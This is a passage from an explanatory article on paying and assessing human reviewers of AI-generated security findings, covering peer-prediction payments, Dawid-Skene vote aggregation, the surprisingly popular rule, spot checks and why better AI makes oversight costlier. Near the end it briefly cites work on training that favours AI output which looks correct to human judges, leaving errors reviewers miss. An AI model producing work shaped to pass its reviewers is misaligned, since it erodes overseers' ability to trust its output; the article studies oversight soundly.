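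The guarantee fails if the peers coordinate. Frongillo considers two reviewers who would always get the same signal, with "valid" and "invalid" equally likely. If they are honest, the original four-task version of DMI pays them 1/4 on average. If they ignore the tasks and both answer "valid, invalid, valid, invalid", it pays them 1 every time.

The temptation is far greater when most findings are valid. In the 94% batch, the same pattern would earn 8/3 points under Aznag and colleagues' table, more than a hundred times the honest average of 0.021. Showing each reviewer the findings in a different random order would defeat patterns based on position, but reviewers could still base a pattern on something that doesn't depend on the order, such as whether a finding's identifier is odd or even.

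### Noisy pay and the ranking of reviewers

Larger batches make pay more predictable, but more slowly than an organiser might hope. Suppose a careful reviewer judges 100 findings from the 94% batch, and the organiser sets the points so that average pay is $10,000, just enough to cover the work. The standard deviation of pay, roughly its typical distance from the average, is about $6,900 if the organiser picks one random comparison finding for each difference score. Averaging over all comparisons reduces it to about $5,000 and ensures that someone who always answers "valid" earns exactly zero. Under DMI, the standard deviation is more than $10,000, even with the least variable formula.

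These figures matter if the organiser also uses the scores to decide whom to hire again. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) define *measurement integrity* as a payment's ability to reflect the quality of someone's reports. They tested it on peer grading, using simulations in which 500 students each graded four submissions per assignment and the researchers knew the true grades. They also used nearly 11,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University.

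One of the simplest measures, the distance between a student's grades and the average grade for each submission, usually ranked students most accurately. Most peer-prediction payments were less accurate. But the simple measure was easy to game, because simulated students who moved their grades towards the overall average tended to rise in the ranking without grading any better. The best compromise combined a peer-prediction payment with a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. Under one such payment, none of the tested strategies gave a student a meaningful advantage over honesty.

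DMI paid every student zero until the researchers changed the setting. Kong's later bound helps explain this, because grades from 0 to 10 allow eleven answers and would require at least 22 shared submissions. An organiser with two possible verdicts and large batches would do better, but would still have to give each pair of reviewers enough of the same findings to compare their verdicts.

These tests used simulated strategies and existing grades, so they don't show how people respond to the payments. Burrell and Schoenebeck mention one experiment that tested this, in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Students received extra credit for grading quizzes, and those whose credit came from the *peer truth serum* scheme graded more accurately than those under simpler schemes. The experiment did not establish whether they worked harder or reported more honestly.

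### Reviewers who want to reach a threshold

The peer truth serum shows why a good average may not be enough. It awards points for a match in inverse proportion to how common the verdict is. In the 94% batch, a match on "valid" earns 1.2 points and a match on "invalid" earns 6.8. Honest review earns 1.29 points on average, compared with 1 for giving the same answer every time.

Suppose a reviewer needs 6.8 points on a finding to earn a bonus. An honest reviewer has a 5.8% chance of getting them, because both reviewers must reject the finding. Someone who rejects everything unread has a 14.8% chance. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to show that the scheme can reward dishonesty when people care about something other than their average score, such as a bonus threshold or a letter grade.

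They propose a stricter standard, *stochastic dominance*. For every possible score, honest reporting must give at least as good a chance of reaching that score as any other strategy. A reviewer who prefers higher scores then has no reason to lie, however much they dislike risk.

An organiser can meet this standard by paying through a lottery, as the binarized scoring rule does, but the lottery hides much of the difference between good and bad work. With one lottery for each difference score in the 94% batch, a careful reviewer would win 53.6% of the time and an idle one 50%. The prize would have to be about $2,770 per finding to make a $100 review worthwhile, and most of the money would pay people for taking part. Splitting the batch into groups and running a lottery for each preserves more of the difference than running one for the whole batch.

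Zhang and colleagues also designed *enforced agreement*, which fixes in advance how many times each verdict may appear. If a reviewer accepts too many findings, the organiser randomly changes the surplus to "invalid" before counting matches. In the 94% batch, with rejections fixed at 14.8%, someone who always answers "valid" would match a careful peer 74.8% of the time, compared with 82% for an honest reviewer. In simulations, enforced agreement usually separated more informative from less informative reports better than the other schemes that met the standard. However, it meets the standard only for questions with two answers, and reviewers may object to losing money over a verdict that the organiser changed.

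### Borderline findings and severity

The theory so far assumes that a reviewer's signal is either "valid" or "invalid". In practice, a reviewer may think that a finding only just qualifies as a vulnerability. Frongillo and colleagues study what happens when signals vary continuously and the organiser announces a threshold above which reviewers should accept a finding.

In their basic model, signals follow a bell curve. Suppose the bar is high enough that reviewers reject 80% of findings, and signals contain equal amounts of shared information and individual noise. A reviewer whose signal is at the bar then expects the peer to reject with probability 0.69. Because that is less than 0.80, the difference score gives "invalid" an expected score of -0.11 and "valid" an expected score of 0.11. Reviewers just below the bar also have reason to accept, so the bar drifts down. Wherever the organiser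 sets it, the bar settles only when reviewers accept half the findings. DMI has the same result. Simple matching is worse, because a bar set anywhere but the middle drifts until everyone gives the same verdict.

Real findings may not follow a bell curve. When the researchers skewed the distribution, the final bar moved, but the organiser still could not choose it. This is a serious limitation for a project such as curl, which deliberately raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for more levels than necessary, such as low, medium and high, paying them by correlated agreement, and letting the organiser decide which levels count as "valid". This made more bars stable in their model.

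Another way round the problem is to ask reviewers which findings are worse. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) have reviewers rank the same items and pay them for each pair they order the same way as a randomly chosen peer. Five findings make ten pairs, so two reviewers whose rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring findings each earn nine-tenths of the maximum.

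Simple agreement works better for rankings than for "valid" or "invalid" because, before anyone looks, either finding in a pair is equally likely to be the worse one. A reviewer who orders the pair at random therefore matches the peer half the time. Two careful reviewers who each order a pair correctly 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree 68% of the time. Under the paper's assumptions, honest ranking meets the stochastic-dominance standard, even if reviewers know much more than a ranking can express and some are more accurate than others.

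Reviewers may also sort findings into tiers. These resemble a severity scale, but the organiser must decide beforehand how many findings belong in each tier, so a batch of trivial bugs would contain as many "critical" findings as a batch of serious ones. The researchers tested the method on simulated rankings and existing data about sushi preferences, not on paid reviewers. The method's guarantee fails if reviewers agree to rank findings by identifier.

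### Scoring the written reasons

A reviewer who rejects a finding usually explains why, and the explanation may contain more evidence of the reviewer's work than the verdict does. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) scores written reviews by how well they help a language model predict another reviewer's review. The model supplies the probabilities that an organiser would otherwise have to know or estimate. A language model also summarises and rephrases the reviews before scoring, so that reviewers aren't rewarded for having similar writing styles.

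Two people can write similar reviews by paraphrasing the item's summary. A second version of the method therefore rewards a review only for how much it improves the prediction of a peer's review beyond what a synopsis allows. For security findings, the AI-generated report could serve as the synopsis. A reviewer who repeated its description of the flaw would then earn little. A reviewer who explained that an earlier check makes the code unreachable could earn more if the peer also noticed this.

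The researchers tested both versions on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The average score fell when they replaced a human review with one written by GPT-4, and fell further with GPT-3.5. Subtracting the synopsis made both drops larger. The basic version also gave lower scores to deliberately degraded paper reviews and Yelp reviews.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a reviewer could use a much better model to write the explanation. The experiment also compared scores for existing text and did not test whether the payment made anyone review more carefully. The theoretical guarantee of honest effort holds only when the language model's predictions are accurate enough, and their accuracy would need to be checked separately for explanations about code.

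### When the type of bug gives the answer away

The payments for valid-or-invalid verdicts treat the findings in a batch as *exchangeable*, meaning that each has the same chance of being valid before anyone reviews it. Security findings rarely meet this condition, because a report with a working reproducer is more likely to be valid than one without, and some bug types produce more false alarms than others.

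Suppose half the findings in a batch are memory errors, of which 80% are valid, and half are logic flaws, of which 20% are valid, so half of all the findings are valid. A lazy reviewer looks only at the type of finding, accepting every memory error and rejecting every logic flaw. A careful peer accepts 74% of the memory errors and rejects 74% of the logic flaws, so the lazy reviewer matches the peer 74% of the time. Their verdicts on unrelated findings match half the time, so the lazy reviewer's average difference score is 0.24, compared with 0.32 for a careful reviewer.

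At $312.50 a point, the lazy reviewer makes $75 per finding for almost no work, while the careful one makes $100 and spends the full $100 on the review. If both reviewers go by the label, they always agree and earn 0.50 points each. This is an uninformative equilibrium that pays better than honesty, which the difference score was supposed to prevent.

The remedy is to choose the comparison finding from the same class as the shared one. A reviewer who answers only from the class label then gives the same answer for every finding in that class and earns nothing.

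| Average difference score | Compared across the whole batch | Compared within each class |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, careful peer | 0.32 | 0.205 |
| Reviewer who goes by the label, careful peer | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both go by the label | 0.50 | 0 |

With the remedy, a point has to be worth $488 to cover a careful review, because the organiser no longer pays for agreement that comes from the label. Without it, looking beyond the label would add only 0.08 to the score, so a point would have to be worth $1,250.

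Rankings need a similar correction. If reviewers know that memory errors are usually more severe than logic flaws, they can rank every memory error higher and agree on many pairs without opening a file. The organiser can avoid rewarding this by paying only for pairs of findings from the same class.

Scoring within classes works only for differences the organiser has recorded. Reviewers might also base their verdicts on the project's name, the report's length or how confident it sounds. The organiser can test which features predicted verdicts in past batches and divide the findings by those features, but each division leaves fewer findings to compare within a class and makes pay noisier. The organiser cannot divide findings by something it never sees, such as the answer an AI assistant gave to both reviewers.

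## Estimating verdicts and reviewer skill from the votes alone

When reviewers disagree about a finding, the organiser has to decide whether to accept it and what to pay each reviewer. These decisions need different methods, because even when a rule combines verdicts very accurately, reviewers can sometimes earn more by being dishonest if the organiser also uses it to set pay.

Suppose one reviewer is right about 90% of findings, a second about 70% and a third about 60%, whether or not the findings are valid. The first says "invalid" and the other two say "valid", so a majority vote accepts the finding. The probability of these three verdicts is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if the finding is valid and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if it is invalid. When half of all findings are valid, this one has a 0.042 / 0.150 = 28% chance of being valid, so the majority is probably wrong. When 94% are valid, the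 chance is 86%, so the majority is probably right, but only because most findings are valid.

A weighted vote accounts for both skill and base rate. A reviewer with accuracy *q* gets a weight of ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), which is 2.20 for the first reviewer, 0.85 for the second and 0.41 for the third. A base rate of *p* adds ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) to the "valid" side, which is 0 at 50% and 2.75 at 94%. The organiser picks the side with the larger total. At a 94% base rate, a finding that the two best reviewers reject and the weakest accepts still has a 53% chance of being valid. "Invalid" becomes more likely only if all three reject it.

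### Learning how good each reviewer is

The organiser usually doesn't know these accuracies. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating reviewers' skill and the true answers together, using only the verdicts. Their model gives each reviewer a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often that person gives each answer to each kind of finding. When verdicts are either valid or invalid, the table's two unknowns are the share of valid findings the reviewer accepts and the share of invalid findings the reviewer rejects. The model assumes that these shares are the same for easy and hard findings, and that reviewers' errors are conditionally independent given the true answer.

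Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, describe how to fit the model with an algorithm called *expectation-maximisation*. With the base rate included, it works as follows:

1. Take a majority vote on every finding and treat the results as the truth for now.
2. For each reviewer, calculate the share of apparently valid findings they accepted and the share of apparently invalid ones they rejected. Set the base rate to the share of findings that appear valid.
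3. Use these figures and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each finding is valid.
4. Go back to step 2, this time counting a finding with a 70% chance of being valid as 0.7 of a valid finding and 0.3 of an invalid one. Keep going until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the three reviewers above judge a very large batch in which half the findings are valid. The first pass estimates their accuracies at 85%, 81% and 73%. The estimates for the two weaker reviewers are too high because their own votes help form the majority that the organiser compares them with. Later passes gradually move the three estimates apart and closer to the true figures. From the sixth pass on, the best reviewer's vote outweighs the other two combined.

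Estimating both the share of valid findings and the share of invalid findings that each reviewer accepts protects the organiser against lazy reviewers. Someone who accepts everything has a share of 100% for both, so their verdicts don't change the probability that a finding is valid. A simpler model with one accuracy figure per reviewer would rate this person 94% accurate in the batch where 94% of findings are valid, and give them a weight of 2.75, compared with 2.20 for a careful reviewer.

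The method has often beaten majority voting on real data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested it on five sets of labels from crowd workers. It reduced the error rate from 24.1% to 11.1% for identifying birds, and from 26.9% to 15.7% for rating search results on a five-level scale. On the other three sets, it reduced the error rate by three to five percentage points. But Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, warn that the method is sensitive to wrong assumptions, while majority voting is robust to them.

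The estimated probabilities can also be inaccurate. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 sets of human labels. Majority voting, with the share of votes treated as a probability, was underconfident, with an average gap of 12 percentage points. Dawid and Skene's method was overconfident, with an average gap of nearly 14. An organiser who drops findings with less than a 20% estimated chance of being valid would therefore drop some that deserve another look. A standard correction more than halved the gap for Dawid and Skene's method, but it requires some findings with known answers.

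### When agreement reveals skill

Reviewers' accuracy can be estimated without knowing any of the correct answers, based on how often different pairs of reviewers agree. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assess a diagnostic test and have no perfect test to compare it with, as Evans (2022) explains in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*.

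In the example, the first and second reviewers agree on 66% of findings, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 54%. Call the accuracies *a*, *b* and *c*. If errors are independent, doubling the first pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1), and likewise for the other pairs. The three results are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two that involve the first reviewer and dividing by the third gives

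(2*a* − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64,

so 2*a* − 1 is 0.8 and *a* is 90%. With only two reviewers, the organiser would have one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first reviewer right only 10% of the time. If all three reviewers reversed every verdict, they would agree as often as before. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) resolves this by assuming that more than half the reviewers do better than chance when their accuracies on valid and invalid findings are averaged. The method also requires independent errors and at least three reviewers who do better or worse than chance. Under these conditions, a large enough batch reveals the base rate and both shares for every reviewer.

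The assumption that reviewers judge independently matters most. Suppose two reviewers always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while a third works independently and is right 90% of the time. Under the model, two reviewers can agree every time only if neither makes mistakes, so it estimates that both are perfect. If half the findings in the batch are valid, it estimates the third reviewer's accuracy at 66% instead of 90%.

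The rarity of invalid findings also makes it hard to measure how well a reviewer catches them. A reviewer who judges 200 findings from the 94% batch sees about 12 invalid ones. Even if the organiser knew which of the 200 were valid, the estimated share of false positives the reviewer catches would typically be off by about nine percentage points, compared with two for the share of valid findings they accept. A reviewer who catches only 70% of false positives would still have a one-in-four chance of catching at least 10 of the 12. Reducing the typical error to three points would take about 1,670 findings per reviewer, or $167,000 of careful reviews.

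Estimates of reviewer skill are worse when the organiser doesn't know which findings are valid, and they are least accurate for the skill it most needs to measure, rejecting invalid findings. In Jaffe and colleagues' formulas, an error in measuring how strongly reviewers' verdicts correlate affects the estimated share of invalid findings rejected almost 16 times as much as the estimated share of valid findings accepted. This factor is the ratio of valid to invalid findings, 94 to 6. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that every estimation method has the same general problem, because the best achievable squared error is inversely proportional to a class's share of the findings.

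### Panels of people and language models

Language models can supply extra verdicts cheaply, and researchers have recently adapted these methods to combine model verdicts with human labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders per text and found that individual models generally agreed more with the coders' majority than with single coders. Some of the disagreement between people and models is therefore individual variation, which voting reduces, so adding model verdicts may help.

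AI models often share training data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which tests models on checking company accounts, cites a proof that such dependence can change which answer is most likely to be right. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to four AI readers of administrative texts and notes that, without reference answers, the method can recover at best what the readers agree on. People who use the same tools may also make errors that aren't independent. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), all five annotators agreed 8% of the time unaided and 38% of the time when they saw a model's labels highlighted in advance.

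The dependence between votes can itself be used as information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses many questions to estimate how different models' answers correlate, and its methods consistently beat majority voting without any known answers. When people and models agree, *JABER* (2026) tracks two explanations, that the label is right or that they share a bias, and updates both as more judgments come in. This suits security findings, where a well-written but mistaken report might convince everyone.

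Known answers also help estimate accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) classified code comments with only two language models, too few to estimate each model's accuracy from their agreement alone, so it started the estimation from 400 labels that people had checked.

Severity ratings are harder to handle because Dawid and Skene's model treats "low", "medium" and "high" as separate categories. With five levels, it has to estimate 20 numbers per reviewer, instead of two for a yes-or-no verdict. If severity is really continuous, *AGORA* (2026) proves that forcing it into categories reduces accuracy however many items the judges rate.

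### When an informed minority is right

Giving more weight to better reviewers doesn't help much if an ordinary reviewer notices something that everyone else missed. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find the right answer even then. As in the Bayesian truth serum, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The organiser chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

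The paper's main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "No" gets more votes than the group predicted, so the rule selects it. The two sides were about equally sure, so confidence doesn't show which answer is right.

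A security finding with a convincing mistake could work the same way. Suppose half the findings in a batch are valid, and 90% of reviewers accept a valid finding, while 60% accept an invalid one. Reviewers know these figures, so a reviewer who accepts a finding expects 78% of the others to accept it, and one who rejects it expects 66%. For an invalid finding, the average prediction is 73%, but only 60% accept it. "Invalid" is therefore surprisingly popular, even though most reviewers accepted the finding.

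With five such reviewers per finding, the rule would catch 66% of the invalid findings, compared with 32% for majority voting. It would also wrongly reject 8% of valid findings instead of 1%.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Overall, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting, with reductions of 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. In the skin-lesion study, 25 dermatologists judged 80 images of lesions already diagnosed by biopsy, and the rule again did better than majority voting.

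The art study is the most relevant to a batch in which most findings have the same verdict. Few artworks sell for more than $30,000, so people who are unsure guess low, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the professionals' majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%. In a majority vote on security findings, reviewers who know that most findings are valid could similarly outvote those with real evidence of a false positive.

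However, the rule only works if votes depend on what reviewers saw. If the organiser of the 94% batch asks which verdict is more likely, even careful reviewers all say "valid" and there is no minority to find. The organiser has to ask what the review itself suggested.

Results for predictions are weaker. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the rule with majority voting in three preregistered studies. Among all participants, the rule did worse on American football games (51.4% correct against 53.9%) and slightly better on elections (80.0% against 79.1%). Among only those who had scored well on a knowledge test, it did better on both football (60.2% against 59.0%) and elections (82.7% against 79.5%). It also did slightly better among basketball fans in the third study. These differences are small, but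 they suggest that the rule needs a reasonably expert group.

It also assumes that people answer honestly. A reviewer who wants a finding rejected can predict that hardly anyone will reject it, which makes "invalid" look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by using the truth serum to set reviewers' pay, so that a false prediction costs them money.

### Why a good aggregate can be a bad basis for pay

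An organiser who treats an accurate combined verdict as the truth and pays reviewers for matching it may reward them for saying "valid" regardless of what they found. Suppose three careful reviewers, each 90% accurate, judge every finding in the batch where 94% are valid. The best rule rejects a finding only if all three reject it, and it is right 98.3% of the time. But under this rule a single "valid" vote decides the result, so a reviewer who says "valid" is certain to match it.

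Leaving out the reviewer's own vote doesn't solve the problem. The best rule for combining the other two verdicts rejects a finding only if both reviewers reject it. A reviewer who gets the signal "invalid" expects both to reject it 30% of the time, so reporting "valid" still matches the combined verdict more often, as it does with a single peer's verdict.

*Surrogate scoring rules* use estimated error rates differently. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, take a randomly chosen peer's verdict as a noisy substitute for the truth and correct the payment for the noise. Let *a* be the chance that the peer rejects a valid finding, and *b* the chance that the peer accepts an invalid one. If *S* is the payment under a proper scoring rule for a report *r*, the reviewer earns:

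- [(1 − *b*) × *S*(*r*, valid) − *a* × *S*(*r*, invalid)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the peer says "valid"
- [(1 − *a*) × *S*(*r*, invalid) − *b* × *S*(*r*, valid)] / (1 − *a* − *b*) if the peer says "invalid"

For a careful peer, *a* and *b* are both 0.1, so the first payment is 1.125 × *S*(*r*, valid) − 0.125 × *S*(*r*, invalid). If the finding is valid, the reviewer gets the first payment 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The *S*(*r*, invalid) terms cancel in the average, leaving exactly *S*(*r*, valid), which is what the organiser would pay if they knew the truth.

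The same correction works for the base-rate bet, the scheme that paid $2,083 for a correct "invalid" and $133 for a correct "valid" in the 94% batch:

| | Peer says "valid" | Peer says "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer says "valid" | $150 | −$17 |
| Reviewer says "invalid" | −$260 | $2,344 |

A careful reviewer still averages $225 per finding, and looking at the finding is still worth $100 to them. The organiser pays no more on average than if it knew every answer, but individual payments vary more. If the peer were only 60% accurate, the reviewer would have to receive $6,250 for a rejection that matches the peer's vote and lose $4,167 for one that doesn't.

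### What the correction requires

The organiser has to estimate *a* and *b* from other reviewers' verdicts. Let *A* be the share of valid findings that peers accept, *B* the share of invalid findings they accept, and *p* the base rate. The organiser counts how often one, two and three randomly chosen peers all accept the same finding, which gives three equations:

- *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* = 0.852
- *pA*² + (1 − *p*)*B*² = 0.762
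- *pA*³ + (1 − *p*)*B*³ = 0.685

For careful reviewers in the 94% batch, solving the equations shows that peers accept 90% of one kind of finding and 10% of the other, and that the first kind makes up 94% of the batch. The solution doesn't show which kind is valid, so the organiser has to know whether more than half the findings are valid, but doesn't need the exact base rate.

Liu and colleagues also assume that at least three reviewers judge each finding, their errors are conditionally independent, the findings are similar before review, and each reviewer applies the same strategy throughout. With enough reviewers and findings, honest reporting is then a reviewer's best strategy whatever the others do, as long as the others' verdicts contain some information. If everybody accepts everything, *a* + *b* equals 1, so the formula cannot be used and the organiser pays nothing. Accepting everything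 is still an equilibrium, as it is under the difference score.

Mistakes in the estimates *a* and *b* can distort payments more when a batch is lopsided. Liu and colleagues give an upper limit on this distortion, and for mistakes of the same size it is about 70 times as high in the 94% batch as in a nearly even one. Asking peers for plain verdicts also gives a much better reference than the original design, in which peers report probabilities and the organiser turns each report into a verdict by a weighted coin toss. In the 94% batch, a careful peer who gets the signal "invalid" still reports a 64% chance that the finding is valid, so the toss usually comes up "valid".

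Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of existing forecasts and answers, comparing each person's surrogate score with their score against the truth. Under the quadratic rule, the correlation was above 0.8 in nine sets. The peer truth serum and correlated agreement never reached that level, and DMI did so in at most two sets, though the researchers caution that those schemes were designed for different goals. The tests favored the method in one respect, because the sets averaged between 18 and 1,301 answers per question, many more than a security finding would get. The forecasters had also already given their answers, so the tests couldn't show whether the payments would make anyone work harder.

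### Reputation and its side effects

An organiser could also use estimated skill to decide whom to rehire, who gets the difficult findings, or how much each reviewer earns per hour. This avoids paying large prizes for single findings, but the result depends heavily on how the organiser measures skill.

One common measure of skill, called Wawa, is how often a person agrees with the majority. Singer and colleagues describe using it to weight that person's vote. In the 94% batch, the majority is nearly always right if there are many reviewers and most are careful. Someone who accepts everything unread then does better than a careful reviewer, as with the fixed bonus, and also gets a heavier vote.

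A better measure adds Dawid and Skene's two shares, the share of valid findings a reviewer accepts and the share of invalid findings they reject, and subtracts 1. This gives 0.8 for a careful reviewer and zero for anyone who always gives the same answer or guesses at random. But half of the rating depends on the few invalid findings the reviewer saw, so after 200 findings from the 94% batch, an organiser could easily keep a mediocre reviewer over a good one.

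Reputation can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. When highly rated reviewers' verdicts count for more, they largely determine what the organiser takes to be true, so other reviewers have a reason to predict them. If others start to copy the leading reviewers, agreement rises and the model gives both groups higher ratings. A reviewer who correctly rejects a finding that the leading reviewers accepted loses reputation, then influence, and perhaps future work that could have corrected the rating. Highly rated reviewers may also be able to work less carefully for a while before their rating falls.

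These effects follow from the incentives, but no experiment seems to have measured how people review when such estimates decide their pay or their next assignment. Studies of Dawid and Skene's method mostly use labels from people who had no reason to influence the model. Surrogate scoring avoids part of the problem because the reference verdict and its estimated error rates both come from other people, so reviewers can't use their own votes to change the standard they are scored against. It can't protect against a whole group drifting towards the same answers. To guard against that, the organiser needs to check at least some verdicts against answers from outside the group.

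## Lazy reviewing, spot checks and planted findings

An organiser can get outside answers in two ways. A *spot check* is a trusted re-examination of a random sample of verdicts, and the organiser uses the results to set pay. A *planted finding* is one that the organiser already knows the answer to and adds, unmarked, to the reviewer's queue. Both cost money, so the organiser needs to know the smallest number that will work. That number depends on how tempting it is for reviewers to give a verdict without examining the finding.

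### The verifier's dilemma

Designers of blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a central authority, have a similar problem. Some participants (provers) submit work such as the result of a long computation, and others (verifiers) earn money by checking it. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, describe the *verifier's dilemma* in three steps:

1. If the system deters cheating, no rational prover cheats.
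2. If nobody cheats and checking costs something, a verifier does best to report "Success" without checking.
3. If no verifier checks, nothing deters cheating.

An impossibility theorem shows that no payment scheme has an equilibrium in which the prover and the verifiers are all honest all the time, given three premises. The premises are that a verifier can report only "Success" or "Fail", that checking honest work always gives "Success", and that checking has a cost.

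The proof is short. If the prover is honest, a verifier who checks will always report "Success". A verifier who skips the check and writes "Success" sends the same report, gets the same pay under any scheme, and avoids the work of checking. Even a huge reward for catching a cheat makes no difference, because the prover isn't cheating. The theorem does allow equilibria in which people act at random. Zhao and colleagues mention one system, opML, in which provers sometimes cheat and verifiers sometimes check.

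False positives from an AI system are mostly accidents, so deterrence doesn't remove them. In the 94% batch, 6% of findings are invalid whether or not anyone checks them. The premise that honest work always passes also fails, because a careful reviewer gets the signal "invalid" for 14.8% of findings. A reviewer who checks therefore gives different verdicts from one who doesn't, and a payment scheme can reward the difference. Only the premises that there are two possible reports and that checking takes effort still hold, and the theorem doesn't follow from those two alone.

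Errors can become strategic again if submitters earn money for accepted findings. A submitter who learns that reviewers accept everything has no reason to filter out bad findings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case between accident and strategy, in which training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges. The errors that remain are then more likely to be ones that reviewers miss, even if nobody intends to deceive them.

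### Why better findings make review more expensive

Accidental errors make it possible to reward honest review, but doing so costs more as the errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. They suggest that an organisation may respond by giving up on review and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI system that keeps reviewers engaged.

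*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result. In its model, the AI system's answer is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). Effort matters only when the AI system is wrong, so *p* multiplies any reward for extra accuracy. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct answer, average pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. Other formulas may slow this growth, but if they depend only on which answers were correct, average pay still has to rise without limit as *p* approaches zero.

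The model assumes that checking never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Careful reviewers in the running example do make that mistake, so at a 94% base rate a fixed bonus fails completely instead of just becoming expensive.

The theorem does not apply to the base-rate bet, because the bet pays more for a correct "invalid" than for a correct "valid". Its average cost stays at $225 per finding, however good the findings are. But the prize for a correct "invalid" is $125 divided by the share of invalid findings, so it rises from $2,083 when 6% are invalid to $12,500 at 1% and $125,000 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a reviewer would do an average of $100,000 of work for each invalid finding. Few people would accept those terms, even if the average pay were fair.

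### When peer prediction needs more checks, not fewer

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) shows that checking some verdicts and using agreement between reviewers to set pay for the rest can require more checks than ignoring agreement altogether.

They had peer grading in mind. A student who reads an essay carefully learns something about its quality, but can also see its length at a glance. In their model, each reviewer can either spend effort to get an informative signal or use one that takes no effort. The effortless signal is the same for every reviewer and unrelated to the item's quality. For a security finding, it could be whether the identifier is odd or even. A shared language model could also supply an effortless signal, which would be more informative than the identifier.

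The first part of their argument covers every scheme that uses only reviewers' reports, works with three or more reviewers, and doesn't require the organiser to know how signals are distributed. If the low-effort signal and the informative signal have the same statistical pattern, the scheme has to pay the same for both, because payments depend only on the reports. All the reviewers are then better off reporting the low-effort signal than working honestly. This doesn't happen in every setting, but no scheme of this kind can rule it out.

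The second part adds spot checks. With some probability, the organiser obtains a trusted verdict and pays the reviewer for matching it. Otherwise, the organiser either pays a flat sum or uses peer prediction. With the flat sum, a reviewer should look if the chance of a check times the extra pay that looking earns when there is a check is at least the cost of looking. This holds whatever the other reviewers do.

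Under peer prediction, the organiser also has to give reviewers a reason not to rely on the low-effort signal. It can raise the check rate until honest work pays everyone more than using that signal, or until a reviewer would gain by abandoning the signal while the others keep using it. The researchers prove that both require at least as many checks as paying a flat sum, provided that reviewers would prefer to coordinate on the low-effort signal if there were no checks and looking took no effort. They show that this condition holds for many schemes, including the difference score, correlated agreement, the peer truth serum and Witkowski and Parkes's three-reviewer scheme.

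The 50% batch illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose trusted verdicts are always right, matching one pays $1,000, and unchecked findings earn either a flat sum or a difference score at $312.50 a point. If every reviewer answers by whether the identifier is odd or even, their difference scores average 0.50 points, compared with 0.32 for honest work.

| Goal | Share of findings to check |
|---|---|
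| Flat sum: looking pays, whatever others do | 25% |
| Difference score: honest work pays everyone more than the identifier rule | 34% |
| Difference score: the identifier rule stops being an equilibrium | 46% |

Several assumptions limit this result. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown treat payments as free, which suits grades and online badges, and minimise only the number of checks. A security organiser also has to pay the rewards, and could halve the flat scheme's check rate by doubling the prize. The paper also requires honesty to be the best equilibrium for everyone, but reviewers who can't coordinate might work honestly under peer prediction without any checks. The result doesn't cover Miller and colleagues' original peer-prediction scheme or Prelec's truth serum, because they don't meet the argument's conditions.

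In the model, the chance of a check doesn't depend on the verdicts, but the researchers suggest that targeted checks might catch coordination more cheaply. For example, if a group's verdicts follow the identifiers, the organiser could check that group first.

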